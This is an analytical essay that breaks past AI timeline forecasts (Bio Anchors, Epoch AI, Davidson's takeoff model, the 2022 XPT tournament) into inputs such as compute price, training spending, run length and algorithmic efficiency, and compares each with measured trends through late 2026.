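# Which components of past AI progress forecasts were actually wrong

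## How can an AI forecast be split into parts and scored?

AI forecasts estimate when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability, such as doing nearly all the mental work that people do. Some forecasters survey researchers, some run prediction markets or tournaments, and some build models based on the computing power that goes into AI systems. These estimates have changed quickly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that expert estimates have shifted from the middle of the century towards the near term across surveys, markets and models.

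If the newer estimates are closer to the truth, the older ones were wrong somewhere. It is hard to find out where, because nobody can check a headline date until it comes. A forecast of 2050 made in 2020 can't be scored for thirty years. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and they want independent bodies to compare the influential models with events as evidence comes in. Models based on computing power suit this kind of checking. The best known is Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra built at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and presented in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where TAI is short for transformative AI. The model required her to forecast what computing would cost and what developers would spend on it, and other people can measure both long before 2050.

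### From dollars to effective compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a machine's speed. An AI model learns by adjusting many internal numbers, called parameters, to fit data, and its training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Forecasters count numbers this large in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A doubling is about 0.3 OOMs.

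Price-performance, the number of FLOP that a dollar buys on the best available hardware, has to be calculated. For a 2023 forecasting model, Epoch AI multiplied a leading chip's speed by the number of seconds it would stay in service and divided by its price, which it set at $5,000. This gave 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2023. The result depends on the assumed working life of the chip and on how much of its rated speed it is assumed to reach in practice. Cotra put that share at about a third, according to the essay series *Transformative AI and Compute*. Assuming full speed instead would give about three times as many FLOP per dollar for the same chip, a difference of about half an OOM.

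Spending is what a developer pays for the computing in its largest training run. Developers can rent chips by the hour or buy them, and the two ways of counting can give different results. Suppose a company owns a billion dollars' worth of chips and trains one model on them for three months and the next for six. The second run uses twice as many FLOP, but the company's bill for chips has not changed. A forecaster who counts rented hours would record a doubling of spending, while one who counts purchases would miss the extra computation unless run length is a separate input. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 post-mortem on Astral Codex Ten, gives run length its own line and says earlier forecasters ignored it. That is a little unfair to Cotra, who used an hourly rental price, so a longer run would mostly show up in her accounting as more spending.

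Algorithmic efficiency has to do with methods, not machines. To measure it, researchers fix a level of performance and record how much training compute the best method of each year needs to reach it. If the best method of 2020 needed 10²⁴ FLOP and that of 2025 needs 10²³, efficiency has risen tenfold, and one FLOP in 2025 does the work of ten in 2020. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain:

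> effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × efficiency gain since a base year

Effective FLOP depends on the base year of the algorithms used to measure it. Cotra uses 2020 algorithms, and Epoch AI's 2023 model uses 2023 algorithms. Algorithms improved between those years, so 10³⁰ effective FLOP is easier to reach on Cotra's scale than on Epoch's.

Since the three terms multiply, their yearly growth factors multiply too. Suppose spending doubles every year, while FLOP per dollar and efficiency each grow by a factor of 1.26. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.26 × 1.26, or about 3.2, each year. That is growth of about 217%, not the 152% you get by adding the percentages (100, 26 and 26). The logarithms do add: 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5 OOM a year. If the largest training run today uses 10²⁴ effective FLOP and a forecaster thinks human-level AI will take 10³², the gap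 is eight OOMs, which would take sixteen years to close at that rate. Many forecasters state doubling times instead of yearly growth. Dividing 0.3 by the doubling time in years gives OOMs per year, so a doubling every two and a half years is 0.12 OOM a year.

No input can grow at a constant rate forever, so modellers add ceilings. Cotra's curves for all three inputs rise exponentially and then flatten. Epoch AI use the formula l × (1 − e^(−v/l)), where v is the value the trend alone would give and l is the ceiling. The result is almost exactly v when v is far below l, and close to l when v is far above it. A badly chosen ceiling therefore has little effect on a forecast until the trend gets near it, which matters when scoring a forecast made only six years ago.

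### How Bio Anchors arrives at a date

Cotra asked in which year a developer could first afford the compute to train a "transformative" model, one that, with many copies running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To answer this, she needed to estimate how much compute training such a model would take with 2020 methods and how much a developer could afford in each later year.

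Nobody had data on the requirement. She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and looked for ways to say how much computing had gone into making one. This gave her six "anchors". The evolution anchor is all the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons, and the lifetime anchor is what one brain does between birth and the age of 32. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The remaining three assume a neural network that runs on roughly the brain's computing power and has as many parameters as current designs of that size would have. These neural-network anchors share a formula:

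> training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of separate stretches of experience the model needs in order to learn, which rises with its size. H is the length of each stretch in subjective seconds, which is roughly how long it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. Because H multiplies everything else, each tenfold increase in H raises the requirement tenfold. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought it could plausibly be anywhere from one subjective second to several subjective years. The three neural-network anchors stand for short, medium and long values of H.

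She then spread 90% of her probability over the six anchors and kept 10% for the chance that all of them were far too low. This gave a probability distribution over the FLOP required, spanning many OOMs. For each year from 2025 to 2100, she estimated how much compute a developer could afford, based on its price and the willingness to spend, and lowered the requirement to allow for better algorithms. She lowered it separately for each anchor because she reasoned that an already low requirement leaves less room for savings. The probability that a developer can afford enough compute by a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below the affordable amount. Epoch AI's guide to the report gives these probabilities as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

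Nearly all of the spread in those dates comes from the requirement. The model gives the price of compute and the efficiency of algorithms a single path each, with no range. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes on Astral Codex Ten, thought this made the model overconfident. Single paths also make the model easier to score, because each can be compared directly with the measured one.

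Epoch AI's 2023 model has the same structure but no fixed paths. In each of many runs, a computer draws the growth rates, the ceilings and the requirement at random, then finds the first year in which the product of the three inputs exceeds the requirement. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of runs in which this has happened by then. Epoch based the requirement on a scaling law, a regular relation between a model's size and data and its error in predicting text, without using comparisons to the brain. The median was 2029, about two decades before Cotra's.

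### What the Takeoff Speeds model adds

Cotra and Epoch both took their growth rates from past trends. In his 2023 Open Philanthropy report on takeoff speeds, Tom Davidson tried to model what produces those trends. He kept the identity (he writes "software" for efficiency) and made each term respond to investment. In his model, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research brings a fixed number of doublings in FLOP per dollar, and software works the same way, so both improve faster if research budgets grow faster. He also split spending into the world's total spending on AI chips and the fraction of it that goes into the largest training run. That fraction can rise very quickly for a few years before it hits a limit.

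The larger addition is AI's own labour. Davidson set one requirement for AI that could readily perform all cognitive tasks and a lower one for AI that could perform 20% of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. His best guess was that the two are four OOMs apart, with anything from one to eight plausible. Between them, AI takes over more and more tasks, both in research and in the wider economy. If AI does a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x), so automating half the tasks at least doubles output. The gain can be larger because AI workers can far outnumber the people they replace, but the tasks still left to people limit it. On Davidson's best guess, the limit is about eightfold when half the tasks are automated.

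At each time step, the model multiplies the three terms, converts the effective compute into a share of tasks automated, speeds up research and economic growth accordingly, and computes new values of the three terms for the next step. On Davidson's best guesses, going from 20% to 100% of tasks takes about twelve years with human investment alone and about five when the speedup from automation is included. Using the same distribution of requirements as Cotra, he got a median date of 2043 against her 2053, even though automating every cognitive task is a higher bar than hers. (Accounts differ slightly on the model's median before rounding.) The model has no term for training data, and it ignores delays between developing an AI system and putting it to use.

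### The tournament of 2022

Bio Anchors and the Takeoff Speeds model rest largely on one person's judgment each. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, holds the judgments of 169 people on identical questions. They were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, together with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the arrangement: from June to October 2022 participants forecast, argued and revised, with bonus payments for persuasive reasoning and for guessing correctly what the others would say. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither camp had moved the other much. There were 172 questions, with horizons such as 2024, 2030 and 2050.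 Outcomes are in for 38 of them, and the next batch falls due in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Three of the questions correspond to inputs of Bio Anchors, as Rose Hadshar pointed out in a comparison she wrote with the institute. They asked for the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing speed, the spending on compute in the largest AI experiment, and the gain in training efficiency on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Participants gave a median and four other percentiles for each. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model, it returned a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2100, which was higher than the superforecasters' own estimate when the institute asked them directly.

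### Four kinds of error, two yardsticks

The natural measure of error in an input forecast is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the observed value to the forecast value, which gives the error in orders of magnitude (OOMs). An input that turns out a hundred times larger than forecast is two OOMs off. The same measure works for dollars, chips and algorithms, and the errors of the three inputs add up to the error in effective compute.

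It does not show how much the mistake changed the forecast date. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived, so we cannot subtract a forecast date from a real one. We can instead calculate an error in years by putting the observed value of one input into the forecaster's own model, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing how many years the date moves. The table applies both measures to the made-up forecast from earlier, which has eight OOMs to cross at 0.5 a year and a date sixteen years away.

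| What the forecaster got wrong | What happens instead | Effective compute after five years | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | The largest run today is 10²⁵ FLOP, not 10²⁴ | 1 OOM too low | 2 years too late |
| Growth rate | Efficiency grows by 0.4 OOM a year, not 0.1 | 1.5 OOMs too low | 6 years too late |
| Missing part | An input the forecaster left out adds 0.1 OOM a year | 0.5 OOM too low | 2.7 years too late |
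| Errors that cancel | Spending grows by 0.2 OOM a year, not 0.3; efficiency by 0.2, not 0.1 | Correct | Correct |

An error in the starting level stays the same size in OOMs, while an error in the growth rate adds up every year, so an early check can easily make the growth error look like the smaller one. In this example, the growth error is only 0.6 OOMs after two years, against a full OOM for the starting level. An error in the compute requirement behaves like an error in the starting level, because both change how much effective compute has to grow, but not how fast it grows. The resulting error in years is smaller when effective compute grows faster, so a requirement ten times too high delays the forecast date by two years at 0.5 OOMs a year, but by only one year at 1 OOM a year.

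Errors measured in years also do not add. If the growth-rate error and the missing part in the table occur together, effective compute grows by 0.9 OOM a year and the date is about 7.1 years too late, though the separate errors, 6 and 2.7 years, sum to 8.7. Correcting the missing part removes 1.1 years of error if it is done first and 2.7 if it is done last. A ranking of inputs by years therefore depends on the order of correction, unlike a ranking by OOMs.

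The last row of the table shows why a correct date is poor evidence that the parts behind it are correct. Bio Anchors may be a real case of this. Alexander observes on Astral Codex Ten that its highest and lowest anchors roughly offset each other, so keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. He can't decide whether Cotra was lucky or whether a weighted average of guesses is supposed to work this way. The only way to tell is to check the anchors one at a time.

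It is just as risky to infer from a wrong date that all the parts of a forecast were wrong. Alexander thinks Cotra's date was about twenty years too late, but he credits her central assumption that progress would come from compute and stay smooth enough to measure. He also thinks she and Davidson were fairly close on spending and price. He attributes most of the error to their estimates of algorithmic efficiency, with several smaller errors in the same direction.

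## Was the price of computing forecast correctly?

Price has a longer record than the other inputs, because people were forecasting AI from the price of computers decades before Bio Anchors.

### The thousand-dollar brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave one such forecast in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He began with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. A retina detects edges and movement about ten million times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

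He expected supercomputers to reach that speed within a decade, but doubted that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when real people were plentiful. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once the computers needed to run them cost about $1,000. Because computer performance was then doubling every 12 months, he expected this to happen in the 2020s.

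The inventor Ray Kurzweil was bolder in his 2005 book. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his forecast as $1,000 buying 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s. A list of his dates in the trade magazine Computerwoche gives 10¹⁶ for 2020. He estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, or roughly 10¹⁶ each, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

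According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second (operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number). That is about 9 × 10¹³ 16-bit FLOP/s per $1,000. Google's TPU v6e gives more than 2 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000 at the price Google pays its manufacturing partners. These are peak speeds, and the prices leave out the rest of the server. You also can't buy just $1,000 worth, since Nvidia's H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025.

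Moravec's forecast holds up well. In 2025 the average dollar bought about 10% less computing than his target, and the cheapest chips had passed it. But his graph reached the brain's level earlier, around 2020, as Grace (2015) noted in an interim check for AI Impacts. She found that a billion FLOP/s cost about $3, against about $1 on the graph, so progress was already about half an order of magnitude behind. Some of his success also comes from counting a 16-bit operation on a specialised chip as equal to an instruction on a general-purpose computer.

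Kurzweil's forecast was much further off. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2020, but at the end of 2025 it still bought two OOMs less. If price-performance keeps growing at the rate Epoch has measured since 2023, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ in about 2037, 10¹⁷ in about 2043 and 10²⁶ in about 2095. Kurzweil's forecast rises by only one OOM between 2020 and the early 2030s, then by nine in the next dozen years or so. Most of his case for a singularity in 2045 therefore depends on a sudden acceleration in price-performance, and the measured trend shows no sign of one.

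### Cotra, the tournament and the measured trend

Cotra was more cautious and forecast that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years. Data from 2008 to 2018 suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 years, but the older, faster trend had lasted much longer, and Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 was a large improvement on its predecessor, the V100.

The XPT superforecasters expected even slower progress. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) uses their median prices for 2024 and 2050 to calculate a doubling time of 4.1 years for computing per dollar. Participants cited the slowdown since 2010, physical limits and a possible war over Taiwan. Some used outdated data, and so predicted that computing would cost more in future than it already did. The question also covered only the retail price of ordinary computing speed, so gains specific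 to machine learning didn't count.

| Forecast or measurement | Period | FLOP per dollar doubles every | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | the late 1990s | 1 year | 0.30 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | early 2030s to mid-2040s | about 5 months | about 0.7 |
| Cotra, 2020 | from 2025 | 2.5 years | 0.12 |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 2024 to 2050 | 4.1 years | 0.07 |
| Epoch AI, measured | 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 years | 0.17 |

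As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave the growth in the cost-effectiveness of computing as 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. That trend covers only three years, but a longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's 2025 GB300 chip is about 37 times as cost-effective as its 2016 P100, which is also 49% a year over nine years.

Both recent forecasts were too slow. Cotra's rate comes to 32% a year, just outside Epoch's interval, and the superforecasters' to 18%. But Cotra would be almost exactly right by an earlier Epoch AI estimate, in which leading chips became 30% more cost-effective each year.

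Her larger mistake was in the starting level of FLOP per dollar, for which she listed three corrections in 2022. The A100 was two to three times as powerful as the V100 she had used as her reference, big companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed, and developers were getting about half of a chip's rated speed instead of a third. Together these corrections raise FLOP per dollar by a factor of six to fourteen, or about one order of magnitude. Her error in the growth rate adds up to only about a quarter of an order of magnitude over five years.

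After the corrections, she expected a dollar to buy 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025. The XPT median was 7 × 10¹⁷ for 2024, and Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar attributed most of the gap to the discounts that big companies get. Using an Epoch estimate, they also judged that the real figure had passed both forecasts by 2023. But Epoch's forecasting model from that year started from 4 × 10¹⁷, below both forecasts. Because these two Epoch figures differ by about an order of magnitude, forecasts of the price level can only be scored roughly.

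A rough check for the end of 2025 gives a similar spread. If a company buys chips at Epoch's average price and runs them for three years at half their rated speed, it gets about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, not counting electricity and buildings. That is close to Cotra's number. If it rents H100s instead, at the $1.70 an hour that SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) gives for October 2025, it gets about 10¹⁸, which would make her forecast half an order of magnitude too optimistic.

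### The shortage of 2026

Epoch's data end in 2025, just before the price of computing went up. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip market, found that the price of a one-year H100 rental rose almost 40% in five months, to $2.35 an hour in March 2026. Contract prices for two common kinds of memory were four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres as a result. Demand for AI, especially from coding agents, used up the spare capacity. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, although the chip was now a generation old.

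Rental prices kept rising through the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that transaction price for mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53. This transaction index differs from SemiAnalysis's, but together they suggest a rise of around 60% in a year. Hardware also became more expensive to buy. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reported increases of more than 15% on many servers shipping from early 2027. In November, Ferreira's *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (2026) reported rises of that size months after customers had signed their contracts. Ordinary graphics cards have also become much more expensive, according to Hively's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026).

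A 60% price rise is 0.2 OOM, which cancels about fourteen months of progress at Epoch's rate. This setback is significant but small compared with the errors in the older forecasts, and it may be temporary. Price-performance grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate spending. It won't be clear whether the trend has paused again or slowed permanently until sales data for 2026 are available. The XPT participants who expected high prices considered war, scarce materials and weak demand for efficient chips as possible causes, but strong demand pushed prices up.

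### The price of getting something done

People who use AI to draft a contract or fix a program care about the price of the finished task, which has fallen much faster than the price of a FLOP. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected current and historical prices for running benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, cites a 2026 study by Emberson and Roodman that found an average factor of thirteen. Epoch AI gives a range of 9 to 900 depending on the level of performance, so a single number can be badly misleading.

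Prices that fall by a factor of five to thirteen a year are falling by 0.7 to 1.1 OOMs, and cheaper hardware, at 0.17, explains only a sixth to a quarter of that. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that more efficient algorithms cut the compute needed to run a model by a factor of about three each year. Combined with a factor of 1.5 from hardware, that lowers the underlying cost by at least a factor of four a year. They attribute the rest of the fall in prices to better ways of serving models and to competition between sellers. Competition can't push prices below cost for long, so the factor of four is probably safer to extrapolate. Even at that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years.

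These declines are for a fixed level of capability. Gundlach and colleagues stress that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from models that cost more to use, so a customer who always wants the best model may save nothing. For a fixed task, though, the hardware shortage has little effect on price. If the price of the task falls tenfold each year, two and a half months of progress offset a 60% rise in the price of computing.

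Forecasters can use the price of a FLOP to work out how large a training run a company can afford, but to work out when AI will be cheaper than a person at some job, they need the price of having AI do that job. Moravec's thousand-dollar test was about a task, but he answered it with the price of computing alone. He assumed that human-level performance would always take 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and wrote that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers' hardware does. In the recent data, the cost of a fixed level of performance falls at several times that pace.

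### Well forecast, or slow to change?

Forecasters often treat hardware as the most predictable input, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that it is perhaps the least uncertain of the three. But a forecast deserves credit only if it beats a simple rule, such as assuming that FLOP per dollar will not improve at all. At Epoch's rate of improvement, someone who assumed this in 2020 would have been 0.87 OOM too low by 2025. Cotra's growth rate misses by 0.26 OOM and the superforecasters' would miss by 0.5 OOM, so both beat the assumption of no change.

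Neither forecast was more accurate than extending the long-run trend. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, almost exactly the rate Epoch has measured since 2023. Forecasters who adjusted that rate downwards would have done better to leave it unchanged, but this was harder to see in 2020 because the previous decade of data did point to a slowdown.

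I think the errors were small mostly because the price of computing changes slowly. Cotra put little work into forecasting it. Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar quote her as saying that she had neither read the chip industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed any hardware experts, and that of all her numbers these were "the most likely to be knowably mistaken". Kurzweil's miss of two orders of magnitude shows that the price is easy to get wrong for someone who expects the trend to change.

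The errors would grow over time. If Epoch's rate held until 2050, Cotra's forecast would be 1.3 orders of magnitude too low by then, and the superforecasters' would be 2.5 too low. When Hadshar ran Cotra's model with the XPT medians, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The two main reasons were slower growth in spending and, to a lesser extent, a slower fall in the price of compute.

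Moravec's forecast of the price of computing was good, but he was wrong that AI would have to wait for cheap machines. He did expect factories to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own, and then copy the results into every robot. But the largest AI data centre that Epoch knows of has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, about 15,000 times that of the factory computers he expected.

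Kurzweil's hardware forecast was wrong, and so was his prediction that the software would come from scanning and reverse-engineering the brain. Developers instead trained neural networks on huge amounts of data. But he also expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse well enough to pass for a person, by the end of the 2020s. That date looks much better in 2026 than his hardware figures do. Genewein and colleagues list an AI system that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

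## How wrong were forecasts of spending and of the size of training runs?

A dollar buys roughly 50% more computing each year, which is far too slow to explain how training runs have grown. Developers also bought more chips and ran them for longer. Forecasting this requires predicting how companies will choose to spend their money, which has proved harder than forecasting prices.

### The trend of 2018 and the cost of continuing it

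In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez measured how fast the largest training runs were growing. Most people call their analysis "AI and Compute", although OpenAI now heads it *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, after a 2012 image-recognition network and the 2017 DeepMind program that taught itself Go. When a paper gave enough detail, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations in the training run. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed, the days of training and the fraction of that speed actually used, which they usually assumed was a third. For AlexNet the two methods agreed to within 10%.

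Training compute had grown 300,000-fold between the two systems. It had doubled every 3.4 months, which is a little more than tenfold growth a year, whereas from 1959 to 2012 it had doubled every two years. Amodei and Hernandez warned that past growth could not show how long the trend would last, but they saw reasons to expect it to continue for several more years. The largest runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. If compute had kept growing tenfold a year, the largest run would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP in 2021 and reached about 2 × 10³² FLOP by the end of 2026.

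Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long spending could keep up with the growth in compute. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including the experiments that led up to it. Compute per run was rising tenfold a year and the price of computing was falling tenfold every four to twelve years, so the cost was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He assumed a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. For the US government he assumed a limit of $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the share the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The cost would reach the company limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government limit in five to six. Much cheaper specialised chips might add three or four years, so he gave the trend ten years at the very most.

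Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a similar argument in 2022. Their simplest calculation assumed that the 3.4-month doubling continued and the price of computing stayed constant. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost around $10 million to train, so on those assumptions its successors would have cost more than $1 billion in 2022 and as much as US GDP in 2026.

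All of them were right that the trend could not last, but cost did not end it. *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the size of the largest run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on the trend would have taken a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Several companies could have afforded that in 2021, but none did it. Growth had paused when runs cost about $10 million, three orders of magnitude below Carey's limit for a company. Carey did say that his dates were upper bounds on how long the trend could last, which makes them little help in predicting when it would end.

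Part of the error came from how the trend was measured. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* notes that the 2018 trend rested on only about 15 systems. A later analysis with more systems put the doubling time from 2012 to mid-2021 at 6.2 months, or 0.58 OOM a year instead of 1.06. Fast growth did return, though at a rate well below the one OpenAI measured. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOM a year.

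### How much did the largest run cost?

Cotra forecast that spending on a single training run would rise from $20 million at the end of 2020 to $80 million a year later and $1 billion in 2025. It would then double every two and a half years until it neared a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Her starting figure was higher than the cost of any published run because she guessed that companies had already trained unpublished models two to eight times larger. In 2022 she became a little less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion by 2025.

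The XPT superforecasters instead forecast too little spending. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest training run of 2024 was below the $50 million that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI spent on GPT-4 in 2022. Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar found it striking that these forecasts were out of date so soon, since the participants made them two years after Cotra's and for an earlier date. Even the high end of the range, the median of the participants' 95th-percentile answers, was only about $70 million for 2025, with a doubling time of more than six years.

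The tournament ended before ChatGPT came out and before OpenAI announced GPT-4. But Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, about half of it in computing, so it was strange to expect that nobody would spend a third of that sum on a single training run before the 2030s.

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) combines compute estimates with chip prices for 124 systems, and estimates that the cost of the final training run rose by about 0.5 OOM a year from 2009 to 2022. The cost estimates for individual systems could be several times too high or too low. The summary, *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning*, forecasts a cost of $380 million for 2025, with a 90% interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion. It then assumes slower growth of 0.2 OOM a year, which takes the largest run past $233 billion in 2040.

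Developers don't publish what their runs cost, so actual costs have to be estimated too. Vladimir Nesov posts detailed estimates of model sizes on the forum LessWrong. In a comment under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, he uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP as a working figure for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. At the end of 2025 a dollar bought about 10¹⁸ FLOP on rented chips and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁸ on purchased ones, so a run of that size would cost between $75 million and $300 million.

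| Forecast | Largest training run in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 2018 trend continued from GPT-3, constant computing prices | about $2 trillion |
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion |
| Extrapolation of past training costs, 2023 | $380 million |
| XPT superforecasters, optimistic end, 2022 | $70 million |
| Rough estimate of the outcome (3 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | $75 million to $300 million |

On this estimate, Cotra's forecast was half to one order of magnitude too high. The superforecasters' median was too low by a similar amount, and the 2023 extrapolation came closest. Another developer may have done an undisclosed training run larger than Fable 5's, which would make Cotra's error smaller and the superforecasters' larger.

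Cotra's 2020 forecast also overestimated the price of computing, which roughly cancelled her mistake about spending. Until she corrected the price in 2022, a dollar in her model bought six to fourteen times less computing than it did afterwards. At the old price, her $1 billion would have bought about 3 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, close to the estimated size of a real frontier run. At the corrected price it would buy 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about ten times too much, so correcting only the price made her forecast of training compute worse.

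### Run length

Training compute also depends on how long the chips run. The worked examples in OpenAI's appendix show how much this matters. AlexNet trained on two chips for five or six days. A later search for good neural-network designs ran on 800 chips for 28 days and used about 5,400 times as much compute. The number of chips accounts for a factor of 400, faster chips for a factor of 2.7 and the longer run for a factor of five. Run length therefore supplied 0.7 of the 3.7 OOMs, or nearly a fifth.

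Neither Cotra nor Davidson modelled run length separately. Cotra prices compute by the hour, so a longer run counts as extra spending. Davidson counts spending on chips, which stays the same however long they run. A modeller could compensate by raising the share of that spending that goes into the largest run, but then the share would no longer match Davidson's definition.

Run length can't grow for long, though. Lengthening a run from one month to three adds about 0.5 OOM of compute, and lengthening it from three months to a year adds another 0.6. With a run longer than that, the developer would end up with a model built on old chips and methods while its competitors released several newer ones. A forecast that leaves out run length will therefore be too low by up to about one OOM after some years of lengthening runs, and the error will then stop growing.

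It is also getting harder to say when a training run ends. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both practise continued pretraining, in which a lab trains an existing model on more text instead of starting again. If he is right, several releases may share most of their training compute, and an outsider can't tell how much to count for each.

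### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Until recently, nearly every figure for the training compute of the leading commercial models was an outside estimate. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

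Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said the same day that some of the models had used far less than that. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, he admitted that publishing the figure would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, but thought the question had become too important to keep quiet about.

The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification on social media cited by backslashN. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. The explanation therefore cannot be that Anthropic left out the expensive part.

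But the disclosure is qualified by "most", and Nesov thinks that Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. The disclosure also covers only released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that Kaplan's charts show three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic has not released.

The count is also ambiguous. Chips can do arithmetic on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and on Nvidia's Rubin chips 8-bit arithmetic runs 4.4 times as fast, so the same chip time can give very different totals. Anthropic did not say which kind it counts. It is also unclear how Anthropic counts a model that learned from a larger model's outputs, as Nesov suspects one of the Opus models did.

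The disclosure is also weak evidence about other companies. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but he has no access to their figures.

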